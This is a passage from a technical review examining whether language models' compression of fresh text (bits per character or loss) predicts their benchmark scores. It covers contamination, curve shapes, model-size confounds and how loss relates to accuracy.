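The other explanation is that choosing between options is a real skill, and the hidden format doesn't measure it. In *OLMES*, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) followed one model, OLMo-7B-0424, through its training. With the options listed, its MMLU score stayed at chance level until it had trained on about 400 billion tokens, then rose well above its score with the options hidden, which levelled off. Questions with "none of the above" as an answer also can't be asked properly when the options are hidden. The hidden format can badly understate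 a strong model's ability. Llama-3-70B scored 93.7% on ARC-Challenge with the options listed and 69.0% with them hidden.

Practice and skill probably both contribute. Yi-34B could not reach 76% on MMLU without recognising many correct answers. But it trails Llama-2-70B on TriviaQA (69.2 against 72.1) while beating it by 7 points on MMLU with the options listed, so it doesn't seem to know more in general. For models of that generation, the correlation between BPC and published MMLU scores is likely to be closer to −0.66 than −0.89, because developers nearly always list the options. Tan and colleagues score the letters A to D and still find a strong rank correlation among newer models, perhaps because most developers now include multiple-choice practice in training.

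### Is fresh text really unseen?

Just as new articles quote old ones, a new GitHub repository can contain years-old code. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* takes its public test set from repositories created between May and November 2024 and removes duplicates and near-duplicates. But nobody can fully check whether such a set overlaps with training data that developers keep secret.

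If a model had memorised even 2% of a web sample perfectly, its BPC would fall by about 2%, or 0.012, and the knowledge line would predict a score about 1.7 points too high.

Machine-written text can bias the test even if no model has seen it. Text written by a language model is easy for that model to predict, and probably also for other models trained on its output. A sample full of text from one developer's models would therefore favour that developer. The code study tries to keep model-written material out of its test sets, and it filters the public one with fixed rules because using a model as the filter could introduce another bias. Tan and colleagues describe no filter for machine-written text in their July 2026 data, although much of the new prose and code online by then was probably machine-written.

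The samples from the 2024 study may no longer be unseen text for any model trained on web data from after 2023. Tan and colleagues collect new text for each round to avoid this problem, but newer text can put older models at a disadvantage because it mentions people and events from after their training. Unfamiliar names can make a model compress the text less well even if it is no worse at mathematics.

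That disadvantage doesn't always decide the ranking. On news from the July 2026 round, Llama-2-13B, released in 2023, has a compression rate of 7.99%, while Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a much larger model released in February 2026, has a worse rate of 8.25%.

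## Does the relation hold for newer models, and is it a straight line?

The newest models in the 2024 study came out early that year, and two later studies have repeated the comparison with newer models. In *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, Shijie Xuyang and colleagues test code models and conclude that the relation is a curve. Tan and colleagues compare 80 base models on text from July 2026 and find that the models that compress best still tend to score highest on MMLU.

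### Newer code models

Xuyang and colleagues first repeated the 2024 coding test with newer code models and found no clear relation between bits per character (BPC) and the average score.

They attribute the problem to the benchmark scores, not the compression measurements. Base models often put their answers in the wrong format or write a placeholder such as "TODO", so the evaluation software finds no code to run. Some developers also mix example instructions and answers into the pretraining text, which raises benchmark scores. All three benchmarks in that test also measure only whether a model can complete Python code.

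Xuyang and colleagues therefore combined nine existing benchmarks into one, OmniCodeBench. It covers several programming languages and gives equal weight to four kinds of task: writing code, repairing it, explaining it and predicting what it does. They tested models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters from nine families, including Qwen2.5-Coder, Code Llama and StarCoder. Their main compression test used the public set of 2024 GitHub code described earlier, which has 17 million characters in nine languages.

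Xuyang and colleagues gave every model a short extra round of training, which they call format annealing, to stop answer formats from distorting the scores. It uses 4,995 questions and answers in the benchmarks' formats, drawn from code changes, documented functions and programming puzzles. They wanted to teach the format without teaching any new programming, so they applied other developers' data-cleaning rules to this material. What remained was probably code the models had already seen.

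One pass through the examples takes only about 39 updates to a model's parameters. The researchers trained each model for up to four passes. After each pass, they checked its answers on MBPP+, an extended version of MBPP, and stopped if no more than 1% were empty. The number of empty answers fell from 136 to 1 for StarCoder2-3B and from 13 to 4 for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B.

After format annealing, the Pearson correlation between BPC and the logarithm of the score was −0.956. Weak models such as CodeLlama-7B moved towards the fitted line once they made fewer format errors. Some strong models did too, and Xuyang and colleagues think this is because annealing removed an unfair advantage they had from instruction data in pretraining. That is plausible, since fine-tuning all models on multiple-choice questions had a similar effect in *Training on the Test Task*. But extra training can also damage a strong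 model, and the experiment doesn't rule this out. The correlation also applies to scores after all the models had the same extra training, so it may not help predict the scores that developers publish.

The relation is much weaker for some parts of OmniCodeBench than for the whole. It is poor for SQL and also for code repair, where the problems are few and hard. On McEval, which tests code generation in many languages, there is hardly any relation. Some models, especially from the Qwen series, kept writing after they should have stopped and filled their answers with repetition and meaningless characters. This pushed the Qwen scores down to single digits. OpenCoder-1.5B also beat the much larger OpenCoder-8B, solely because of its results in C and C++. Averaging over many tasks hides anomalies like these. Xuyang and colleagues accept that BPC can't yet accurately predict a score on any particular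 benchmark.

### What "logarithmic" means here

Xuyang and colleagues call the relation logarithmic because the logarithm of the score, C, falls in a straight line as BPC rises:

log C = a − b × BPC.

With natural logarithms, this is the same as

C = exp(a − b × BPC),

where a and b are constants fitted to the models. The score therefore rises exponentially as BPC falls. Each reduction of a given size multiplies the score by the same factor, whereas on a straight line it adds the same number of points. If a reduction of 0.1 BPC raises a score from 20% to 30%, another 0.1 would raise it to 45% on the exponential curve and to 40% on the line.

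Xuyang and colleagues argue that a curve like this is to be expected. Weak models lack the knowledge to solve most of the problems, so a small improvement in compression raises their scores only a little, while the same improvement can raise a stronger model's score a lot. They think the 2024 study found a straight line because it covered only a short stretch of the curve.

Their statistical evidence for the exponential is a comparison of two errors in different units. The RMSE is 0.057 for the fit to the logarithm of the score and 0.115 for a straight line fitted to the score. Scores run from 0 to 1, so 0.115 means 11.5 points. An error of 0.057 in the natural logarithm is about 5.7% of the score, which is 1.1 points for a model that scores 20% and 3.4 points for one that scores 60%. A fair comparison would convert the exponential curve's predictions back into points before measuring the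 error.

The exponential would probably still fit better in that comparison if the reported errors were right, but those errors are hard to reconcile with each other. In an ordinary least-squares fit, the RMSE depends only on the correlation and how much the scores vary. A correlation of −0.956 with an RMSE of 0.057 implies that the logarithms of the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.19. If they were natural logarithms, most scores were within about 20% of a typical score. An exponential curve is nearly straight over such a narrow range, so a line should fit almost as well. An error of 11.5 points would be larger than the error from guessing the average for every model, unless that average was about 60% or higher. Base-10 logarithms would remove this conflict, but an error of 0.057 would then mean about 14% of the score.

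A second test, on private code, has a similar problem. Its correlation is also −0.956, but its RMSE is 9%. If both tests used the same models and benchmark scores, their errors should have been equal. The results are good evidence that newer code models still follow a common trend, but they don't establish that the trend is exponential.

### Eighty models and text from July 2026

Tan and colleagues tested far more models, with 0.1 to 36 billion parameters. They had the models compress 500 samples of each of 14 kinds of text, then tested them on MMLU without any solved examples in the prompt.

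The Spearman correlation between MMLU accuracy and the compression rate (CR) on technical text, meaning scientific papers and code, was −0.884, with a 95% interval from −0.942 to −0.783. This interval is probably too narrow, because 17 of the 80 models are from the Qwen series. The correlation was −0.871 on all 14 kinds of text together. Each of the nine technical categories by itself gave a correlation between −0.853 and −0.883, so the choice of technical text makes little difference.

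The result shows that compression still ranks models well, at least on MMLU. It doesn't show whether the relation is a straight line, because squaring every MMLU score would leave the Spearman correlation unchanged.

MMLU is also only one benchmark, and it dates from 2020. Researchers who forecast benchmark scores now use harder tests. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), for example, uses recent mathematics competitions, graduate-level science questions and competitive programming problems. A competition problem may take a long chain of correct steps, whereas a model can do well on MMLU by recognising the right option.

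Tan and colleagues also fitted a curve for how compression improves with size:

CR = 3.200 × P^−0.290 + 5.328,

where P is the total number of parameters in billions and CR is a percentage. The curve accounts for 91.5% of the variation between models (R² = 0.915), with a typical error of 0.29 percentage points. It gives a CR of 8.53% for a model with one billion parameters and 6.97% for one with ten billion. Each tenfold increase in size roughly halves the distance to 5.328%, the value that the curve approaches but never reaches.

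Since size predicts compression this well, and larger models usually do better on MMLU, size could account for much of the correlation of −0.884. But compression reflects more than size. Qwen3.5-4B compresses better than Llama-2-13B, a 2023 model about three times as large, with an average CR of 6.98% against 7.23%.

A model that compresses one kind of text well usually compresses other kinds well too. Across the 80 models, the correlations between compression of scientific papers, code, encyclopedia articles, news and fiction range from 0.80 to 0.97. Even code and news are correlated in these raw figures, and the earlier finding that they are unrelated appears only after an adjustment.

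The paper's main text describes this adjustment as removing each model's overall CR, but a figure caption describes it as removing the effect of model size. The caption is more likely to be right. If the adjustment removed overall CR, each model's deviations would roughly cancel out across the kinds of text, so code should have a strongly negative correlation with at least some of them. Instead, its correlation is 0.84 with scientific papers, positive with encyclopedia articles and about zero with news.

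If the adjustment was for size, then among models of similar size, how well a model compresses news does not predict how well it compresses code, though it does correlate with how well it compresses fiction, at 0.81. The choice of text therefore matters most when comparing models of about the same size, which is where a compression score would be most useful.

### Other comparisons

Two other papers appear to test the relation directly but add little evidence. In *Ranking LLMs by compression*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2024) report that models that compress better also perform better. They measured compression for five models but compared only three of them on HellaSwag and only two on each of the other two benchmarks. Two points can't show whether the relation is a straight line, because a line fits any two points. Most of the benchmark scores come from other papers, which may have used different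 prompts, and the models compressed text from Wikipedia, which they had probably seen in training.

*Information Capacity* (Yuan, Shao and Li, 2025) compares its measure for 56 open models with their scores on MMLU, on Chinese exam questions and on LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming problems. However, information capacity measures efficiency. It is the sum of the bits a model saves per token and a constant, divided by the logarithm of the computation per token. A tokenizer that produces longer tokens saves more bits per token even if the text as a whole compresses no better. The measure's correlations with average token length are above 0.98.

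Information capacity can rank models differently from ordinary compression. Gemma-3-12B has a much lower information capacity on code than Hunyuan-7B (0.04 against 0.19) and a much lower LiveCodeBench score (25.7 against 57.0). But in the July 2026 data from Tan and colleagues, Gemma compresses Python slightly better, at 4.82% against 5.04%, so compression alone would have put this pair in the wrong order. The comparison may be unfair to Gemma, though, because the LiveCodeBench scores are the highest in the developers' reports and probably come from post-trained versions.

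In *SuperValid*, Sun, Tian and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on harder benchmarks and larger models. They tested the base versions of recent open models, including Qwen3, Kimi K2, GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-V3. Their 16 benchmarks include MATH, college mathematics and questions from China's 2024 university entrance exam. They grouped the benchmarks into six areas and predicted each model's average score in an area from its loss on a text made for that area. An S-shaped curve fitted well, with a mean squared error that averaged 0.00151 across the experiments, or a typical error of about 4 points.

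However, this test did not use fresh text. A language model picked out the concepts behind the benchmark questions, a search found web pages about those concepts, and a language model rewrote the pages as explanations and worked problems. In the knowledge area, the typical error was 2.6 points with the rewritten text and 4.8 points with the original web pages, so ordinary text would probably predict the scores less well.

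Sun and colleagues also measure loss per token, which isn't comparable between models with different tokenizers. They used a Qwen model to rewrite the text, which may have made it easier for Qwen models to predict. Even so, the results suggest that loss can track scores among much stronger models than those in the 2024 study, if the text is close enough to the benchmark's subject.

### Why the line has to bend

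On a benchmark of four-option questions, random guessing scores about 25%, and no model can score above 100%. A straight line has neither limit, so the 2024 line for knowledge, if extended, predicts scores over 100% when BPC is below about 0.28 and negative scores when BPC is above about 1.00.

Near the floor, compression can improve a great deal without changing the benchmark score. Schaeffer and Koyejo's untrained models are an extreme case. They all score 22.95% on MMLU because they always choose the first option, but they encode the correct letters at anywhere from 4.34 to 10.00 bits per byte (BPB), depending on the tokenizer.

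*Signal and Noise* (2025) finds that small trained models also do no better than chance on some hard tasks, although the number of bits they need for the correct answers still shows which models are better. Differences between scores near chance are mostly luck, so *SMELT* (2026), which tests a new model design against a standard one, counts wins on MMLU in only the 30 of its 96 comparisons where the standard model scores at least 10 points above chance.

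A straight line and a curve are hard to tell apart in the middle of the range. Suppose a model with 0.50 BPC scores 30% and one with 0.40 BPC scores 45%. The next table shows what a straight line, an exponential curve and an S-curve through those two points would predict for other models. The numbers are invented, and the benchmark has a floor of 0%.

| BPC | Straight line | Exponential | S-curve |
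|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | −15.0 | 8.9 | 5.8 |
| 0.60 | 15.0 | 20.0 | 18.3 |
| 0.50 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| 0.45 | 37.5 | 36.7 | 37.2 |
| 0.40 | 45.0 | 45.0 | 45.0 |
| 0.30 | 60.0 | 67.5 | 61.0 |
| 0.20 | 75.0 | 101.3 | 74.9 |

At 0.45 BPC, the three predictions are less than one point apart. The typical error of the 2024 coding fit was 4 points, so a study would need very many models in this range to tell the three shapes apart. The predictions soon diverge outside the range, where the straight line predicts a negative score at 0.80 BPC and the exponential curve predicts more than 100% at 0.20 BPC. But the line and the S-curve stay within about three points of each other from 0.60 down to 0.20 BPC, so a line can work well over quite a wide range even if the true relation is an S-curve.

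The S-curve that Sun and colleagues use is

score = g + (1 − g) ÷ (1 + exp(α(L − β))),

where L is the loss and g is the score from guessing, such as 0.25 for four options. At a loss of β, the model is halfway between guessing and a perfect score, which is 62.5% in this case. The constant α sets how steep the curve is.

For a weak model, L is far above β and the exponential term is much larger than 1. The formula then becomes approximately

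score = g + (1 − g) × exp(−α(L − β)).

This is an exponential curve on top of the floor. If the floor is zero, it has the same form as the equation from Xuyang and colleagues. In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) had already fitted an exponential with a floor to models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. They used it to predict the average error of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 17 tasks to within one percentage point.

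The exponential and the straight line can therefore both approximate the same S-curve, the exponential for weak models on hard tasks and the line for models with scores in the middle. The 19 models in the 2024 knowledge test had average scores of roughly 48% to 66%, where a line should work best. When a benchmark becomes easy for the best models, their scores bunch up near the top and the curve flattens. None of these studies shows that the S-curve is exactly right, but unlike the exponential and the line, it can't predict an impossible score.

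Models built in different ways may also need different curves. *Breaking the Token Ceiling* (2026) finds an exponential relation between BPB and benchmark errors both in models that read tokens and in those that read single bytes, but the two groups get different benchmark results at the same BPB. In *SMELT*, the new design scores higher on MMLU than its loss would predict on a curve fitted to the standard models.

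Compression also has a limit, because even a perfect model couldn't know in advance which name comes next in a news story. The bits that always remain are the text's entropy, and nobody knows exactly how many there are. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) puts the entropy at 2.56 nats per token, or roughly one bit per character, which agrees with Shannon's estimate. But an estimate from a language model is only an upper limit, because a better model may need fewer bits, as Gemma-4-31B already does for English fiction.

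The limit also depends on how much of the text a model can use. Scheibner and colleagues found that the code length for web pages was still falling after about 10,000 characters of context, although for poetry it seemed to level off.

The curves for model size don't settle the question either. For English fiction, Tan and colleagues get a limiting CR of 6.0% (0.48 BPB) when they fit all 80 models, and 7.5% (0.60 BPB) when they fit only the best models at each size. The true entropy can't depend on which models they fit, so these limits are better read as descriptions of current models.

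As models get closer to the limit of compression, the differences between them shrink. According to the size curve for all kinds of text, going from 10 to 100 billion parameters would save 0.064 BPB, and going from 100 billion to a trillion only 0.033. Both figures are extrapolations, since the largest model in the data has 36 billion parameters. If benchmark scores keep rising, the same gain in points will correspond to smaller and smaller differences in compression, so small errors from tokenizers or contamination will distort the predictions more.

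## Why would fewer bits go with more correct answers?

There are two plausible explanations. The direct one is that a model can't reliably predict some words without knowing a fact or working something out. To predict the word after "The capital of Australia is", it has to know the capital, and to predict the number after "17 × 6 =", it has to multiply. Benchmark questions require the same sorts of facts and inferences, so a model that predicts text better should also answer more of them correctly. The other explanation is that a larger model trained on more data usually both compresses text better and scores higher, and the relation might reflect little more than this common cause.

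The direct explanation and the one based on model size can both be true. If the direct explanation is right, then among models of the same size, the one that needs fewer bits should still tend to score higher. If size explains everything, bits per character (BPC) should not help predict scores once we know the number of parameters.

Part of the correlation comes from how some benchmarks are scored. On HellaSwag, ARC-Challenge and MMLU, Huang and colleagues took the answer with the highest probability as the model's choice, so the score and the loss are both calculated from the probabilities the model assigns to text. But this can't be the whole explanation, because models write out their answers on TriviaQA, and it has the strongest correlation of the five knowledge benchmarks.

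### From loss to accuracy

The direct explanation relies on a chain of four quantities:

1. the loss on a large text, averaged over all its tokens
2. the probability of the correct answer to a particular question
3. how that probability compares with those of the wrong answers
4. accuracy, which counts each question as simply right or wrong

A model can improve on any of these without improving on the next.

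The first step loses information because most tokens in a text have little to do with any benchmark question. Suppose a text has 1,000 ordinary tokens and ten that each complete a fact, and a benchmark asks for those ten facts.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Bits for each ordinary token | 2.00 | 1.96 |
| Bits for each answer token | 2 | 6 |
| Total bits | 2,020 | 2,020 |
| Average bits per token | 2.00 | 2.00 |
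| Probability of each correct answer | 1/4 | 1/64 |

Model B predicts grammar, punctuation and stock phrases slightly better than Model A, but predicts the facts much worse. These differences cancel exactly, so the two models have the same compression score on this text. But if both give the most likely wrong answer a probability of 1/8, A gets all ten questions right and B gets none.

Real models are unlikely to differ this neatly, since more training tends to improve both kinds of prediction. Text on the benchmark's subject also contains more tokens that resemble answers, which would explain why compression of that text predicts scores better than compression of text on other subjects.

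Still, averaging the loss over tokens seems to lose useful information. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to forecast a model's accuracy later in training from its losses on individual tokens and its accuracy so far. Across 66 tasks, the forecasts were on average 44% better than those from S-shaped curves based on the average loss. The earlier accuracies probably account for some of that gain, but the network also beat other methods that used only the average loss.

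The text used to measure loss can change which models look better. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed models that Gadre and colleagues had trained on different public datasets. Among models with the same loss on web text, those trained on one dataset scored higher on CoQA, a test of conversational reading, than those trained on another. The order reversed when the models compared had the same loss on computer code.

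Lourie and colleagues also found that accuracy improved smoothly and predictably as loss improved on only 18 of 46 tasks, or 39%. On the others, accuracy was noisy, showed no trend, jumped, or got worse as loss improved. Gadre and colleagues had predicted the average over 17 tasks very accurately, so an average can be predictable even when many individual tasks aren't.

*Paloma* (2023) found that no single text source ranked its six models the way all eight of its benchmarks did. That is weak evidence, because the benchmarks' own rankings were inconsistent, with an average correlation of only 0.513 from one training checkpoint to the next.

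### The wrong answers matter too

Even a model's exact loss on the correct answer doesn't determine whether it gets the question right. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a four-option question a probability of 0.4, a loss of 1.32 bits. If it divides the other 0.6 equally among the three wrong answers, each gets 0.2 and the model picks the correct answer. If it puts all 0.6 on one wrong answer, the model picks that answer instead, though its loss is the same.

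This example comes from *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), which measured how much is lost in the later steps of the chain. The researchers tested five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and, for each question, calculated the correlation between the models' scores and their training compute (the amount of calculation used to train them).

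For about 90% of the questions in ARC-Challenge, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75. That share fell to about 40% when Schaeffer and colleagues divided the probability of the correct answer by the total for all the options. Scoring each question as right or wrong weakened the correlations further. The Brier score, which gives partial credit based on the probabilities, did not restore them because it also depends on the wrong answers.

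Larger models typically give more probability to the wrong answers as well as the right one, perhaps because they have learned what an answer to such a question looks like. For a given probability of the correct answer, the probability of the wrong ones can vary by many orders of magnitude.

These results are about single questions, so they don't contradict the correlations of about −0.9 in the 2024 study, where each score is an average over many questions, which removes much of the randomness. But Schaeffer and colleagues point out that shifts among the wrong answers don't simply cancel, because a shift only matters when a wrong answer overtakes the right one or falls behind it. They also start from the loss on the correct answer, so their figures leave out whatever correlation is lost in the first step of the chain.

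In their work on tokenizers, Schaeffer and Koyejo divide the cost of a correct answer into three parts:

bits for the correct answer = −log₂ P(any of the options) − log₂ P(correct option, given one of the options) − log₂ P(exact wording, given the correct option).

The bits needed to encode a correct answer can be split into three terms. The format term covers giving any of the listed options, the decision term covers picking the correct one among them, and the rendering term covers its exact wording. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test depends only on the probabilities behind the decision term. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 1/64 and the four options have a combined probability of 1/16, with only one possible wording for each. The format term is then 4 bits, the decision term is 2 and the rendering term is 0. If the probability of every option doubles, the format term falls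 to 3 bits and the total falls from 6 to 5, but the model still chooses the same option.

Schaeffer and Koyejo measured these terms in 49 trained models, from two sets in which the tokenizer varied. The decision term accounted for less than half of the difference in bits per byte (BPB) in all sixteen combinations of model set, benchmark and question format. When they scored the text of the answers rather than the option letters, the decision term's share was between 3% and 46%. Most of the improvement in BPB therefore came from changes that don't affect accuracy. However, models from different developers probably differ more in what they know, so the decision term may matter more in a comparison like the 2024 study.

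The last step, converting probabilities to right or wrong, hides progress that doesn't change the model's choice. If the probability of the correct answer rises from 0.01 to 0.20 while a wrong answer stays at 0.30, accuracy doesn't change. *Signal and Noise* replaced the usual scores with the bits per byte a model needs to encode the correct answers. For 90% of the benchmarks, this made comparisons between models with 150 million parameters a better guide to comparisons between models with one billion.

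The strength of the relation also depends on the benchmark. Xu (2026), in *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics*, studied models that had been compressed in a different sense, by simplifying their parameters to make them smaller. The strength of the correlation between perplexity on Wikipedia text and accuracy ranged from 0.77 for HellaSwag to 0.20 for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

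Xu suggests that a model does well on HellaSwag by finding the natural continuation, whereas both answers to a BoolQ question can be equally fluent. WinoGrande, which had a correlation of 0.45, deliberately excludes questions that can be answered from surface patterns in the wording. This explanation is reasonable, but it rests on six benchmarks and on damaged models, which may behave differently from models that had less training.

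When a model has to write a program or a solution instead of choosing from listed options, many different answers can be correct. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) finds that the probability a model gives to a single reference solution still predicts how often it succeeds within a given number of attempts, about as well as training compute does. The paper leaves open why. One possibility is that a model that gives the reference solution a high probability also gives high probabilities to other correct solutions.

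### Confidence and accuracy

In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) prove that a model can have an almost perfect loss on an answer and still get it wrong. In their task, the model reads a string of bits and a stop symbol, then has to repeat the string exactly.

The proof assumes that the model is a transformer that predicts each token from the earlier ones. Its position encoding must meet a mathematical condition called compactness, as most common ones do. The model must always output the most probable symbol and never give any symbol a probability below some tiny minimum. The proof also assumes that there is an infinite string the model can copy up to any length, always giving the correct next bit a probability that exceeds 1/2 by some fixed margin.

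Under these assumptions, for every sufficiently long prefix of that string, there is another string of the same length that the model fails to copy, even though the model's average loss on the two is almost the same. If the model copies the original string with complete certainty, its average loss on the strings it fails to copy approaches zero as they get longer.

The failed string can be the original with a single bit flipped. In a very long string, one flipped bit hardly changes the model's probabilities, so the model outputs the original string and gets that bit wrong. The mistake adds a penalty for only one token, so in a string of 10,000 bits, a penalty of 20 bits raises the average loss by 0.002 bits.

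Veličković and colleagues saw this in a small transformer trained to copy and, less clearly, in Gemma 3 4B. They used strings of 0s, with and without a 1 at the end. As the strings got longer, the losses on the two versions got closer, while the probability of copying the final 1 correctly collapsed.

The theorem shows that such failures must exist, but not that they are common. It also compares two inputs to one model, whereas a compression study compares different models on the same text. It is a precise version of the problem with Models A and B, where an average over many easy tokens can hide the one token that decides whether an answer is correct.

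Their second argument does compare models. Suppose a model answers questions with two options, is right a fraction *a* of the time, and always gives its chosen answer the same probability *c*, which is its confidence. Its average loss is

loss = −a × log₂ c − (1 − a) × log₂(1 − c).

An equal-perplexity curve shows all the combinations of accuracy and confidence that give the same loss. A more accurate model can be on the wrong side of another model's curve, as these examples calculated from the formula show:

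| Model | Accuracy | Confidence | Loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 70% | 60% | 0.91 |
| D | 75% | 95% | 1.14 |
| E | 80% | 60% | 0.85 |
| F | 75% | 80% | 0.82 |

Model D is right more often than C but has a higher loss, because its loss on each confident mistake is 4.3 bits. At that confidence, it would need an accuracy of about 80% to match C's loss. Model F has a lower loss than E even though it makes more mistakes, because E is much less confident than it should be. For any given accuracy, the loss is lowest when confidence equals accuracy. If a model is completely confident, a single mistake makes its loss infinite.

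Veličković and colleagues trained a transformer to predict whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones, and saved a checkpoint every 100 training steps. On new strings of up to 16 bits, the lengths used in training, loss and score had a correlation of −0.94 across checkpoints. On 128-bit strings, the correlation was positive, and the best-scoring checkpoint had one of the highest losses.

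These are checkpoints of one small model on an artificial task, but they suggest when loss is most likely to be misleading. Much of the style and content of fresh web pages is familiar to a language model, so these pages are closer to the first test than to the second. Schaeffer and Koyejo similarly conjecture that compression is a good proxy for ability only when a model's predictions are already close to the true distribution of text.

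### Does model size explain both?

Good evidence supports the common-cause explanation. Among the 80 models that Tan and colleagues tested, size accounts for most of the variation in compression. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) combines scores from several benchmarks into a measure of general ability. Within each model family, that measure rises almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute (R² above 0.9).

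Mixing models of different sizes can create a strong correlation between two measures that are otherwise barely related. Schaeffer and Koyejo found an example in 56 training runs from an earlier study of vocabulary size. Two ways of adjusting loss for the tokenizer had a correlation of 0.989 across models with 33 million to 1.13 billion parameters. When Schaeffer and Koyejo subtracted the average for each model size from both measures, the correlation fell to 0.057.

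Published correlations between compression and benchmark scores with model size held constant are hard to find. Huang and colleagues do not report any, but they group their results by model size, so correlations can be calculated within each group. The 95% confidence intervals below treat the models as independent.

| Area | Models | Number | Pearson correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
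| Knowledge | 6–7B | 7 | −0.81 | −0.97 to −0.14 |
| Knowledge | 6–7B, without Mistral-7B | 6 | −0.67 | −0.96 to +0.31 |
| Knowledge | 50–72B | 6 | −0.31 | −0.90 to +0.67 |
| Coding | up to 7B | 11 | −0.95 | −0.99 to −0.82 |
| Coding | 6–7B, general-purpose only | 7 | −0.96 | −0.99 to −0.76 |
| Coding | 50–72B | 6 | −0.59 | −0.95 to +0.42 |

With so few models, a single model can change the result. Mistral-7B scores 57.1 in knowledge, six points more than any other model in its group, and leaving it out makes the interval include zero. Among the largest models, Jamba-52B has the lowest BPC on code but a middling coding score. Without Jamba-52B, the coding correlation is −0.89 instead of −0.59.

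A narrow range of scores also weakens a correlation. The six largest models have average knowledge scores between 61.0 and 63.2, a range about as wide as the noise from prompt wording. Even if BPC tracked their knowledge perfectly, the correlation could be weak. Lourie and colleagues found the same effect with BoolQ, which showed no trend among models with similar losses but a clearer one among models with more varied losses. The correlation of −0.31 is therefore not good evidence that the relation disappears in large models.

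A calculation that uses all the size groups together is less fragile. It subtracts the size group's average score and average BPC from each model's own, then correlates the remainders. The four groups are models with up to 7 billion, 13–15 billion, 30–40 billion and 50–72 billion parameters.

| Area | Number of models | Variation in scores due to differences between size groups | Correlation across all sizes | Correlation after removing group averages |
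|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 19 | 88% | −0.94 | −0.58 |
| Coding | 28 | 15% | −0.94 | −0.93 |
| Coding, general-purpose only | 19 | 54% | −0.94 | −0.87 |
| Mathematics, without Qwen | 19 | 40% | −0.95 | −0.94 |

Model size explains much of the relation between BPC and knowledge scores. A model's size group alone predicts its knowledge score quite well, and BPC adds a modest amount of information. The correlation of −0.58 has a 95% interval of about −0.84 to −0.12, and it weakens to −0.43 without Mistral-7B.

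Size explains much less of the correlation in coding and mathematics. Removing the group averages hardly changes the coding correlation, and it remains strong without the specialised code models. Including the three Qwen models weakens the mathematics correlation from −0.94 to −0.84, but it is still much stronger than the correlation for knowledge.

The difference between the areas probably comes from training data. Developers trained most of the general-purpose models on broadly similar web text, so models of the same size tend to contain about the same amount of knowledge. The amount of code in the training data varies far more, and BPC on code reflects this. CodeLlama-7B is Llama-2-7B with further training, mostly on code. That training lowered its BPC on code from 0.354 to 0.268 and raised its coding score from 13.8 to 32.7. It also beats Llama-2-70B, a model ten times as large, on both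 measures (0.287 BPC and a score of 30.4).

So size can't be the only cause, but this doesn't prove the direct explanation. Training on more code makes a model better at both predicting code and writing it. The correlations can't show whether better prediction leads to better writing or whether the extra training improves each separately.

### Models with the same loss

Another way to separate the explanations is to compare models with the same loss but different sizes. If size helps in ways that loss doesn't capture, the larger model should answer more questions correctly.

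*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) plots scores against training loss for the four original LLaMA models, which have 7 to 65 billion parameters. On six tasks, most of the points for all four sizes fall on the same curve. The exception is the largest model early in its training, which does worse than smaller models with the same loss. An extra benefit from size would have the opposite effect, although this exception may come from smoothing in the published graphs that supplied the data. The shared curve supports the direct explanation, at least for models with the same recipe.

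*Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) reached a different conclusion with artificial text. At equal loss, larger models did better by 2.0% to 6.9%, depending on how the researchers generated the text. However, the researchers scored each model by training a simple classifier on its internal activations. This measures how easily a classifier can extract information from the model, which isn't the same as the model's ability to answer a question itself.

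Even models of the same size that train on the same amount of data can differ in ways that loss doesn't measure. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) varied only weight decay, a setting that keeps a model's parameters small during training. For a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 worsened the loss from 2.61 to 2.71 nats per token. But after fine-tuning on particular tasks, the model with the higher loss did noticeably better. A base model's loss measures how well it predicts text, and may not reflect how much the model would gain from further training.

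## Does the correlation survive different training recipes?

Two developers' training recipes usually differ in data, architecture, tokenizer and settings at once, so comparing their finished models can't show which differences matter. Researchers can test the effect of one difference by changing only that part of the recipe and retraining the model.

### Changing one ingredient at a time

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, tested this with small Llama and Mamba models of about 420 million parameters. Llama is a standard transformer, which looks back at each earlier token, while Mamba keeps a running summary of the earlier text. Including openly available models, they had more than 6,000 checkpoints.

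They measured two losses for each checkpoint, one on ordinary text and one on the correct answers to benchmark questions. A shifted power law links the two:

L(answers) = K × (L(text) − E(text))^κ + E(answers).

The two E terms are the lowest losses that any model could reach after training on that data, and K and κ are constants fitted to the checkpoints. The law relates a model's excess loss on text, meaning its loss above that minimum, to its excess loss on answers. Halving the excess loss on text halves the excess loss on answers if κ is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if κ is 2.

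Checkpoints from one training recipe form a curve of benchmark score against text loss, running from high loss early in training to low loss at the end. The researchers changed one ingredient of the recipe, trained again from scratch and checked where the new checkpoints fell. A change that only helps the model learn faster moves it further along the same curve, but one that affects how well the model answers questions at a given loss produces a new curve.

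Changing the training data moved the curve substantially. The next table compares models of about 420 million parameters after roughly 8 billion tokens of training. The losses are averages over five collections of text and five benchmarks.

| Training data | Architecture | Loss on text | Loss on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 |
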